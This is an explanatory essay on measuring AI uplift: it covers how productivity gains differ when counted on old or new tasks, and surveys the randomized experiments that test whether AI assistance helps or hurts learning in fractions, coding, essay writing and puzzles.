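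METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave every participant the same task and had no group without AI. The pilot randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants then had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means giving an AI model additional training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is a speed-up of 1.8 times, or −45% on the scale of the earlier trials.

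Nobody has to work without AI in such a trial, so developers have much less reason to decline to take part. But the −45% is relative to Opus 4.6, so it can't be compared directly with the +19% or the −18%, which are relative to no AI. If people with Opus 4.6 need half the time they would need alone, people with Fable 5 need a little over a quarter of that time. If Opus 4.6 saves no time on this task, people with Fable 5 still need 55% of the time they would need alone. Finding out how much time Opus 4.6 saves would require somebody to do the task without AI.

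## Counting time saved on old tasks or on new ones

METR gave everyone in its pilot the same task, but people at work mostly choose their own tasks, and AI changes what they choose. Someone who can get a chart in two minutes will make more charts. So a baseline has to specify tasks as well as people. Researchers can time the tasks people did before they had AI or the tasks they do now that they have it, and the results can differ widely even if every measurement is accurate.

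Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a note published by METR, define three measures of uplift, the factor by which AI makes somebody more productive. Old tasks are what a person would do on a typical day without AI. New tasks are what the same person does knowing that AI is available, including any work still done by hand. Write $t_j^0$ and $t_j^1$ for the hours that task $j$ takes without and with AI, $x_j^0$ and $x_j^1$ for how much of it the person does before and after getting AI, and $u$ for the value of the whole day's work, such as profit or papers finished. Then:

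$$\text{uplift on old tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^0}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^0} \qquad \text{uplift on new tasks} = \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^1}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^1}$$

$$\text{uplift in value} = \frac{u(x^1)}{u(x^0)}$$

Under some assumptions, uplift in value is at least as large as uplift on old tasks and no larger than uplift on new ones.

### One engineer's working day

METR illustrates this with a software engineer who works eight hours a day, writing documents and pull requests. AI halves the time a pull request takes and makes no difference to documents.

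| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per document | 1 | 1 |
| Hours per pull request | 1 | ½ |
| Documents written | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests written | 4 | 8 |

The old day's work took 8 hours without AI and would take 6 hours with it, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new day's work takes 8 hours with AI and would take 12 without it, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. (As percentage changes in time, the scale METR used for its coding trials, these are −25% and −33%.)

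The gain in value depends on how much the extra pull requests are worth. METR supposes that value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so having many of one doesn't fully make up for having few of the other. Value then rises from 4 to about 5.66, an increase of 41%.

The value of the day's work must rise by at least 33% because the engineer could use AI to finish the old day's work in 6 hours and spend the other 2 on more of the same mixture, producing a third more of everything. If the engineer chooses 4 documents and 8 pull requests instead, that mixture must be worth at least as much. The value can rise by at most 50% because, in 8 hours without AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of the new day's work but chose 4 documents and 4 pull requests. The old day's work must therefore have been worth at least two thirds of the new day's.

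Both arguments assume that the engineer picks the most valuable mixture of tasks and knows how much time AI saves on each. They also assume that a third more of everything is worth a third more, a property called homogeneity of degree one. Real people may violate these assumptions. For example, an engineer might enjoy drafting documents with AI, though it saves no time, and end up writing 6 documents and 4 pull requests a day. Uplift on old tasks would still be +33%, but uplift on new tasks would be +25% and value would rise by only 22%. METR also mentions people who spend time on AI now because they expect the practice to help them later.

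Economists know the same inequalities from price indices. The hours a task takes correspond to the price of a good, so time saved with AI corresponds to a price cut. A Laspeyres index uses the basket of goods that households bought before prices changed, and a Paasche index uses the basket they bought afterwards. Under similar assumptions, the true change in the cost of living lies between the two, a result that METR traces to the economist Konüs in 1924.

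The limits are far apart when AI greatly changes how long some tasks take relative to others. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour either way. With the same formula for value, the engineer spends half the day on each kind of work, producing 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request before AI, and 4 of each afterwards. Uplift is +67% on old tasks, +124% in value and +200% on new tasks. A company that used either time measure to estimate how much more its engineer was worth could be badly wrong.

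In METR's randomized coding trials, developers chose their tasks before random assignment, so METR suspects that they chose tasks somewhere between their old and new ones.

### Work that people do only because it became cheap

In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (an earlier draft), Cunningham (2026) imagines a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Households that had spent almost nothing on gold would save almost nothing on what they used to buy. If they now spent 1% of their income on gold, their new purchases would have cost about twice their income at the old prices, but it would be silly to conclude that they had become twice as rich.

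METR calls the equivalent at work a "Cadillac task", something a person does only because AI has made it quick. *Formal Uplift*, by Cunningham and Whitfill, describes how one of them began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each would once have taken him months, and he had built almost none. They take his having built so few as evidence that the apps were worth little relative to that time, and show that in such cases uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any factor.

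In an example from METR's survey report, an academic spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so uplift on new tasks is 3.9 times. If the website is worth no more than the work it displaced, the academic has gained nothing in value.

However, a task can be worth far less than the time it would have taken without AI and still be worth a lot. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that the company's model Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Nobody had spent four years on this work, which suggests the fixes were worth less than four years of an engineer's time, but they could easily have been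 worth several months.

Such work seems to be common. In an August 2025 survey, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise (Anthropic, 2025). The figure is rough because the *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points, starting with 0–20%. The question also covered only work that no one would have done without Claude, which leaves out tasks that a colleague would otherwise have done. Those tasks are new for the person but old for the company, so a question about each person's own tasks might have produced a higher share.

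### What conversations and code can measure

In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Tamkin and McCrory try to calculate the gain for the whole US economy. They had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user spent on it. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. The team then matched the conversations to O*NET, a database of the tasks in each occupation, and weighted the savings by each task's share of US wages.

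METR summarizes the calculation as 11% of work, measured by wages, multiplied by the natural logarithm of 5. This comes to just under 18%, which METR gives as roughly 17%. Spread over the ten years Anthropic allows for universal adoption, it corresponds to the company's headline figure of 1.8% extra productivity growth a year. Anthropic presents that figure as an exploration of what current models could do, not a forecast.

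The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up efficiency gains. For savings this large, using it amounts to assuming that people keep giving each task the same share of their time. Cunningham calculates how much that matters when AI makes people five times as fast at tasks that take up 10% of their time:

| How people respond to the cheaper tasks | Gain if the 10% is measured before AI | Gain if the 10% is measured with AI |
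|---|---|---|
| They need old and new work in fixed proportions | 8.7% | 40% |
| They keep the same share of time on each | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| They shift time toward the cheaper tasks (elasticity of 2) | 40% | 8.7% |

METR thinks Anthropic's estimate is more likely too high than too low, because the 80% saving comes from new tasks. METR says one might expect the opposite, since Anthropic weights by the old mixture of tasks, which makes the estimate too low in the left-hand column when people shift toward tasks that have become quicker. But O*NET's categories are broad. One covers preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents", and people may bring Claude mainly the memos it can write quickly. Suppose AI makes clerks five times as fast at half of their old document work and doesn't help with the other half. If this holds in every category, only 5.5%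 of old work gets faster, and the estimate falls from about 18% to 9%. If people create enough new tasks within a category to suit Claude, the gain in value can be tiny even when the speed-up in conversations is enormous.

A model also estimates how long the task would take without AI. Anthropic tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable, given that Claude saw only a title and description. But a test on software tasks provides little evidence about legal work or teaching, and Anthropic could not count the time users spent checking or repairing answers after they left the chat.

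METR (2026) used a similar method on 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code. Individual time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain. Of eight pull requests checked from one staff member, 3.5 were work that person wouldn't have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. Several staff members also estimated their own savings, and all their estimates were lower than the model's.

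Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, adapted the method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each accepted change by hand. Epoch AI then added up these estimates for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked on the code. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of these contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% is only two contributor-days out of 101, but the share was still about 1% of 578 at the end of 2025, so the later rise is unlikely to be chance.

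Nobody can write 24 hours' worth of code by hand in a working day, so these contributors produced something they couldn't have produced alone. But it is unclear whether they saved more time on the same kind of work or moved to work that would have been extremely slow by hand. For this reason, Epoch AI calls its figures an upper bound on time saved. The models' estimates agreed more on which changes were large than on how large they were. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

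Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tries to estimate the corresponding increase in value. If researchers spend half their time coding and the rest of their work gets no faster, METR's square-root formula converts eight times the code into $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83, times the value.

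That answer barely changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work, because the amount of code people produce already reflects how much they want. It changes more if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. Using a rough estimate of the extra length from METR's first trial, and assuming that AI helps less with important code, Kwa gets 1.84 to 2.08. His central estimate is about 2.5. He warns that the models assume researchers divide their time sensibly, but researchers may be writing extra code because it's fun.

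### Asking people what they would have done

The METR survey that reported a median speed-up of three times ran from February to April 2026 and had 349 respondents, all technical workers. METR also asked them about value, and the medians on three such questions were between 1.4 and 2 times. One question asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The speed figure was higher, as Cunningham and Whitfill's inequality predicts if people answer the speed question with their new tasks in mind. METR had expected an even larger gap between speed and value.

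These medians come from an unusual group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and other respondents came from METR's staff and their professional networks. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew that developers in its first trial had felt faster with AI while working more slowly. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

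Such questions are hard because respondents have to imagine the outcome that Holland says nobody can observe. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2020) compared participants' ratings of a US job-training program with estimates of its effects from a randomized experiment. The ratings were unrelated to the estimated effects but were related to how much participants' outcomes had changed since before the program. Participants seem to have used their own past as the baseline.

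An AI user who compares their current work with their memory of working without AI will credit AI with whatever else changed, such as growing experience or an easier project. The memory may also be old. METR's respondents had been programming with AI for 19 months on average. A user who instead recalls everything they did last week and imagines doing it without AI is estimating uplift on new tasks, even if the researcher wanted uplift in value.

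Surveys are still useful for finding out which tasks people would have skipped without AI, since a log of finished work doesn't record that. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about their output on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was four times as much as without AI, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. The question excluded new projects but not new tasks within an old project, such as an extra dashboard.

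Asking people the same question again later can also reveal a trend, if their errors stay about the same. METR's respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. But they gave all three answers in one sitting, so the 2025 figure relies on memory. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would at least let it compare their predictions with their later answers.

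Researchers can also watch what people give up. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but nobody had to pay. METR suggests making the choice real by taking AI away from some respondents. Cunningham proposes a milder test that adds a few minutes' delay to AI tasks to see which ones people stop doing. Someone who drops a task because it takes five minutes longer can't have valued it much, even if it would have taken a week by hand.

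### Old tests and new work

The choice between old and new tasks also matters in tests of reasoning. An engineer who has used AI for two years may be worse than before at writing a database query by hand, yet able to design and check whole systems that they couldn't have handled before. A test of query writing would detect the lost skill but miss the new one, while a test of system design would make engineers from before AI look incompetent at work they had no reason to practice. In Anthropic's interviews, engineers described working capably in areas they used to be scared to touch, and some worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and critique code. If people need those skills to notice when AI is wrong, a decline on the old test could be an early sign of problems in the new work, even if that work is still going well.

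## Learning experiments that test everyone without AI

An engineer's lost skill at database queries would show up only if somebody took the AI away and tested the engineer. Learning experiments do this with everyone. Researchers usually give all participants a pretest without AI, randomly assign them to practice with or without it, and then give both groups the same test without AI. The pretest shows whether the groups started with similar skill. It also lets researchers exclude people who can't do the task at all, before AI help can mask their inability.

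Nobody has AI during the final test, but the result still depends on what the control group did during the practice period. Twenty minutes of solving problems by hand may be a harder baseline to beat than 20 minutes of looking for a good web page. The AI group may also have lost its tool only a few seconds before the test. If it does badly, its members may have learned less, or they may just be annoyed at losing the tool.

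### Fractions, reading and a vanishing sidebar

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems and then took a three-problem test without AI. During the first 12 problems, the AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the control group worked alone. The researchers had given GPT-5 every problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Participants in both groups saw the correct solution after submitting a wrong answer and could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

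The ChatGPT sidebar disappeared before the last three problems, which served as the test. The instructions had mentioned that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. The AI group solved 57% of the test problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. They had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, but people with AI could meet that threshold by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. So the exclusions removed many of the weakest people from the control group but few from the AI group.

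In the extreme case, where everyone excluded had solved none of the test problems, including them would lower the control group's average to 54% and the AI group's to 55%, eliminating the gap. If they had solved a fifth of the problems, a gap of 4 points would remain.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before anybody had AI. Liu and colleagues dropped those who solved none of the three or failed the attention check, which removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. This time the AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping (10% for the AI group, 7% for the control group) was small enough to be chance. As a further check, the team compared only people who had solved all three pretest problems, about 140 in each group. Of these, the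 AI group solved 78% of the test problems and the control group 85%.

Exclusion rules don't correct for people who quit partway through. Across the three experiments, the AI groups had 644 members and the control groups 578. If each person was equally likely to be assigned to either group, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the imbalance may be due to chance. But if a few discouraged people in the control groups quit and weren't counted, the results of those who stayed would make unaided practice look better than it is.

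The second experiment also gave the control group a sidebar, showing worked solutions to the three pretest problems, which they had already seen. It disappeared before the test, as the chatbot did, so a sudden change of screen can't explain the remaining 6 points. But losing those solutions is a much smaller change than losing a chatbot that answers every question. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI shifts people's sense of how long a task should take, so working unaided feels like more effort. Some of the gap could then be a reaction to losing the chatbot, and that reaction might be gone by the next morning. The team tested everyone immediately and says it doesn't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

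The control group had about ten minutes of practice, with corrections, at exactly the skill on the test. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was an exact repeat of a practice problem. That is a demanding baseline, and a fair one for a teacher deciding whether to let pupils use AI for exercises. But no group spent the ten minutes doing nothing, so the experiments can't show whether AI made people worse at fractions or failed to make them better.

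The third experiment replaced fractions with reading questions in the style of the SAT, a US college admissions test. The control group had a sidebar of test-taking tips, which also disappeared. After five practice questions, the AI group answered 76% of the test questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. So the loss isn't limited to arithmetic, though this result comes from only 168 people.

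In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the test problems, against 76% for people who asked for hints and 89% for the 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI. Existing differences between people may explain part of the low score among those who asked for answers. The 37 people also beat the control group by 12 points, although neither group had help from AI, so most of that gap must come from who they were. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems, too few to show much about a person. Liu and colleagues say that this part of the analysis isn't necessarily causal.

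### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something closer to learning on the job. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Everyone got the same instructions and usage examples, and had up to 35 minutes. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

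The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the control group on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference. They mean percentage points, since a summary by Anthropic, Tamkin's employer, gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the control group. However, 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percentage points, which matches the averages of roughly 50% and 65% in the charts. In relative terms, the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The sample was small, and the data fit a true gap of anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

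Suddenly losing AI is a less likely explanation here. The quiz was a separate stage with a different kind of work, and the researchers had told participants to expect it, so nobody lost AI in the middle of a problem. Participants did have a reason to rush, because they earned a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as they could. Without AI, the only way to finish was to work out how Trio behaves. The control group ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think helped them learn. The gap between the groups was widest on questions about debugging.

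The AI group wasn't reliably faster, averaging about 23 minutes compared with 25 for the group without AI. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke, a software engineer, attributes this to participants who retyped the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. He calculates that the rest of the AI group was 25% faster. He also argues that programmers who learn less from each task may not learn less overall. If they learn 75% as much per task with AI, they learn as much overall once they complete a third more tasks. Whether that happens in real jobs is unknown, and Goedecke himself suspects that nothing replaces working through code by hand. But his objection identifies a choice that Shen and Tamkin's quiz leaves open, which is whether to compare the groups after the same number of tasks or after the same amount of time.

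### Equal time in a supervised lab

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes, gives both groups the same time limit and finds a learning gain from AI. In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes brought 211 Middlebury College undergraduates into computer labs for an hour. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words on it. All students received a short introductory text and could use Wikipedia and the college library's website. The AI group also had a ChatGPT account open on their screens, while the control group had Google. Two proctors watched each room. In the AI group, 68% of students used the ChatGPT account, while almost no one in the control group used AI.

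Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions unaided. The control group got 56.3% right, and permission to use AI raised this by 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations), or about a third of a question per student. A week later, on ten new questions, students allowed to use AI were ahead by 5.1 points, or about half a question. This was also 0.27 standard deviations, because scores were less spread out on the longer test. Adjusting for take-up, as Cui and colleagues did for Copilot, gives an effect of 0.40 standard deviations on the first test for students who used AI.

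The second session largely removes the problem of abrupt loss, because anyone who lost ChatGPT had lost it a week earlier. But the control group could have had a similar problem, because more than 80% of Middlebury students already used AI and the instructions asked everyone to study as they normally would. Students who normally study with a chatbot may have been clumsy without one, in which case part of AI's advantage comes from taking AI away from the control group.

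Not every test was unaided, either. On the first test, 4.9% of the control group admitted breaking the rules or were caught by proctors, and the rate was 12.6 percentage points higher in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this rule-breaking could account for up to a third of the immediate gain, which would leave a gain of about 0.18 standard deviations.

Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the learning phase. They had little reason to hurry, because nobody could leave until 50 minutes into the session. Contractor and Reyes therefore describe their result as learning per unit of time, and warn that it doesn't imply that widespread use of AI would raise learning overall. The control group's scores rose by about 26 points from the pretest, and AI added nearly 7 more. Outside a lab, people often use AI so they can stop sooner. If learning were proportional to time, a student who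 stopped after 26 minutes with AI would know no more than one who worked for 33 minutes without it.

Contractor and Reyes also sorted the students who used ChatGPT by what they asked it to do. Those who used it to explain things scored 0.44 standard deviations above the control group at first and 0.29 above a week later. Those who had it do the work scored 0.33 above at first and 0.19 above a week later, though the 0.19 could easily be due to chance. Students chose how to use the tool, so the gap between these two groups may be due to differences between the students themselves. Even the students who had ChatGPT do the work showed no sign of having learned less than the control group.

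### Two sections that could both use AI

Experiments in university courses have to keep a control group away from AI for months, while laboratory experiments can do so for just an hour. In *Allowing Generative AI in Class*, Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield (2025) studied two sections of an antitrust economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst for a semester. Rojas taught both, with the same slides, homework and exams. The 29 students in the afternoon section could use AI if they disclosed it, and received advice on using it well. The 28 students in the morning section could not use AI and received advice on other ways to study.

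Students took two midterm exams on paper, without notes or devices, and the sections did about equally well. On the second midterm, after adjustment for earlier grades, the AI section scored 0.2 points lower out of 100, with a standard error of 2.4. A true difference of up to about 5 points in either direction would fit the data. Scores on that exam had a standard deviation of roughly 11 points, so a gain as large as Middlebury's would have been about 3 points. The course was too small to detect a gain or loss of that size.

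Contamination makes the result even harder to interpret. Much of the learning in such a course happens at home, and the homework was essays. Rojas writes in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* that students in both sections "could (and did)" use AI for them, which pulls any difference between the sections toward zero.

Suppose that doing homework with AI lowers a student's exam score by 6 points, and that 90% of the AI section, which has permission, does so. If nobody in the morning section uses AI, the average scores differ by 5.4 points. If 60% of the morning section uses it too, the gap in use is only 30 percentage points and the averages differ by 1.8 points, too small a difference to detect reliably with 57 students. Dividing the difference in scores by the difference in use would recover the 6 points, but Rojas and colleagues surveyed only the AI section about its use of AI in the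 course. They asked the morning section about AI in its other courses, where about two thirds of the students had used it by the middle of the semester.

The adjustment would also assume that using AI has the same effect with and without permission. In Amherst, the afternoon students used AI openly after a lesson on using it, while any morning students who used it broke the rules and had no lesson. Equal exam scores might therefore mean that the lesson made little difference to students who were using AI anyway.

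Rojas chose which section would have permission, so the sections also differed in ways unrelated to AI. He picked the afternoon section because afternoon students had usually done slightly worse. That choice guards against exaggerating a benefit, but it would exaggerate a harm and could make a small benefit look like no effect. However, the afternoon students arrived with slightly better grades than the morning students. They also answered the same exam questions as the morning section, possibly three hours later.

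Students in the AI section reported spending fewer hours on the course outside class. In UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*, Rojas takes this to mean that AI helped them learn "more efficiently and confidently". If the reported hours are accurate, this is the Middlebury result in another form, with students spending less time and getting the same scores. But the hours are self-reported, and the scores may be level for the reasons above.

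Telling people more firmly not to use AI doesn't stop all of them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. Some also used it on the quiz, which is worse than using it during practice because the quiz then partly measures the chatbot's ability. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform, where they could watch recordings of participants' screens, and saw no further cheating.

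Most teachers have no such recordings. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a Brown University course that banned AI, in which students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm. The professor suspected widespread cheating and moved the final into a supervised room, where the average was 48% (Fortune, 2026). The 48-point drop doesn't measure lost skill, because the exams differed and many students left the course before the final. But a researcher who had used the midterm scores as a no-AI baseline might have been comparing AI users with other AI users.

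### Why the results have opposite signs

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For Liu and colleagues' work on fractions, it uses the second experiment, which has the better exclusion rule.

| Experiment | What the control group did | Reason to finish quickly | Time between AI and test | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | Solved the same problems by hand | Fixed pay | None | −0.20 |
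| Liu and colleagues, reading | Answered the same questions alone | Fixed pay | None | −0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Wrote the same code alone | Fixed pay, told to hurry | Minutes | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Read, searched the web and wrote an essay | Little, since nobody could leave early | Minutes, then a week | +0.27 both times |

Part of the explanation may be how closely practice resembled the test. Someone preparing for a fractions test learns by doing fractions, and a chatbot that does them removes that practice. At Middlebury, students practiced by writing an essay but then answered questions about facts and concepts. The control group spent 53% of its time writing. The AI group spent about 5 percentage points less on writing and 4 more on reading and searching. So AI may have helped partly by taking over work that wasn't very useful for the test.

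The rewards also differed. Liu and colleagues' participants earned the same whether or not they learned anything, and could finish sooner by copying. Middlebury students received a lottery ticket for each correct test answer, and had to stay in the room even if they finished early. This would help explain why 57% of the Middlebury AI group, according to the chat logs, asked ChatGPT for explanations when they could have asked for a finished essay. If so, the experiment's rules partly shaped how people used AI, and advice to "use it as a tutor" might not work where the rules reward speed.

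It is less clear whether the kind of help matters. GPT-5 had the solutions to the fraction problems ready, and the coding assistant could write the whole program, but ChatGPT could also have written the whole essay. The participants also differed. Middlebury is a selective college, and students there in the lowest quarter by SAT score or grades gained almost nothing, so a less selective group might have gained little.

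The four experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference reversed the sign of the effect. A good first step would be to repeat the Middlebury experiment but let students leave when they finish. If the gain disappeared, that would mean equal time had caused it.

### Varying how much the AI reveals and what it costs

Two experiments from the University of California, Irvine, keep the task the same and change the AI. Participants use logical clues to put six objects in order. They work for about eight minutes without help, then 20 minutes with or without it, then another eight minutes without it. The control group solves the same puzzles throughout, and everyone sees the right answer after each one. The "AI" is a button that reveals the correct positions of randomly chosen objects, so it is never wrong, but participants can't ask it for an explanation.

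Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, varied how many objects the button revealed in an experiment with 132 participants. Participants whose button revealed three objects did better while they had it, and about as well as the control group afterwards. Those whose button revealed only one object did no better while they had it, and afterwards placed fewer objects correctly per minute than the control group. The researchers suspect that a small hint interrupts people's thinking without making the puzzle much easier. But chance would produce a difference as large as the one between the single-object and control groups about 8% of the time, so the pattern may not be real.

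The average for the three-object group may also mask opposite effects on strong and weak participants. In the last phase, participants who started out strong placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute, compared with 4.82 for strong participants in the control group. Those who started out weak placed 2.63, compared with 3.36 for their counterparts in the control group. The researchers conclude that generous help widens the gap in ability, but they test each gap separately and don't test whether one is larger than the other.

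Wu and colleagues also compared people who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles with people who never asked, matched on their performance in the first phase. In the last phase, the heavy users took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78 for the non-users, and placed 4.15 objects correctly, compared with 4.99. The experiment was randomized, but this comparison is between users and non-users. Matching makes the groups similar in their first eight minutes, but someone who got tired or stuck after that would probably both ask for help often and do badly later.

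One way around this is to set the price at random. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, charged some participants 0.1 points (1.5 cents) for each object revealed and others 0.18 points (2.7 cents).

| Randomly assigned condition | Requests per person | Gain from first phase to last (correct objects per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 1.95 |
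| AI at 2.7 cents | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| AI at 1.5 cents | 6.67 | 1.32 |

People asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and their skill improved less, as one would expect if help displaces practice. The evidence is thin because the study had only 124 participants and the differences in requests and skill gains pass only a lenient statistical test. In the last phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had paid the lower price were slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle against 87 for those who had paid the higher price. That difference in speed is unlikely to be due to chance.

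Comparing groups charged two different prices for AI has two advantages over comparing AI with no AI. Both groups lose the AI button before the last phase, so its sudden loss creates less of a difference between them than it would between AI users and people who never had AI. Everyone also gets some access to AI, which might appeal to the developers who refused to join METR's second coding trial. However, the result covers only the effect of requests that people skip because the price is a penny higher.

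The same experiment shows that assisted performance can be a misleading predictor of unaided performance. When Wu and colleagues used people's scores in the middle phase to predict their unaided scores in the last one, the prediction was too high by 0.22 objects per minute for people who had asked for help and too low by 0.15 for people who hadn't. A teacher who judged progress from homework done with AI would make the same kind of error.

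### What a count of 75 studies leaves out

Deming read 75 studies of AI in education, mostly randomized trials, and classified 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. He had expected worse because the few good studies he could find in January 2026 showed that AI without guidance harmed learning. The newer studies made him more optimistic. To check whether researchers had buried unfavorable results, he looked at the 14 studies whose plans he could confirm were published in advance. Nine were positive, three mixed or null and two negative, almost the same proportions as in the full set. That is reassuring, but with only 14 studies, nine positive results would be unsurprising whether the underlying share was 40% or 80%.

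A count treats a tiny gain and a huge one alike, and it also combines different baselines. Suppose pupils who use a certain AI tutor score 57 on an unaided test. Three teams evaluate it, and each measures everything correctly:

| Control group | Its score | Score with the AI tutor | Entry in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual lessons | 50 | 57 | Positive |
| The same practice software without AI | 57 | 57 | Null |
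| A human tutor | 62 | 57 | Negative |

Studies differ in what they compare AI with. Deming cites a trial in Sierra Leone in which pupils using Google's Gemini learned far more mathematics than pupils who had their usual lessons. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 6,000 US middle-school students, in which the control group used the same practice software with its AI switched off. Usual lessons are the right comparison for a ministry short of teachers, while software without AI is the right one for a school that already owns it. Contractor and Reyes list other studies that compare AI with active learning in class, note-taking, or a human tutor.

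Contractor and Reyes avoid some of this by averaging effect sizes from experiments with a no-AI control group and a test taken without AI. Across their own experiment and 13 others, the mean gain is 0.18 standard deviations, but individual results vary widely. High-school students who practiced with plain GPT-4 scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam, while an AI tutor based on the course textbook raised scores by 0.34. "No AI" can also mean different things. If an AI program is run as extra sessions after school and the control group goes home, the comparison measures the effect of additional teaching time as well as AI.

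The share of positive results in such a count therefore depends partly on which comparisons researchers choose. If the next dozen studies all gave the control group human tutors, Deming's 65% could fall even if the AI taught as well as before.

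## Writing compared with unaided writers, search users and older text

Researchers studying AI and writing have compared chatbot users with people who write unaided, search the web, or get help from an editor, and with people who wrote before chatbots existed. The best-known experiment compared chatbot users with unaided writers and search users, and also recorded brain activity.

### Essays with ChatGPT, Google or nothing

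In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people, mostly students from around Boston, into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT as its only source, one could use Google without AI answers, and one had no tools. Participants stayed in the same group for three sessions and had 20 minutes per essay, on SAT questions such as whether we should always think before we speak. They wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which recorded tiny voltage changes at the scalp. The team used these recordings to estimate connectivity, or how strongly the signals from different parts of the head are related.

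Connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the Google group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

Comparing ChatGPT with no tools measures a chatbot's effect on someone who would otherwise work unaided. Outside an exam room, a student without a chatbot would probably look things up, so Google is the more realistic baseline for homework. Comparing Google with no tools shows whether any outside source would have had the same effect as ChatGPT.

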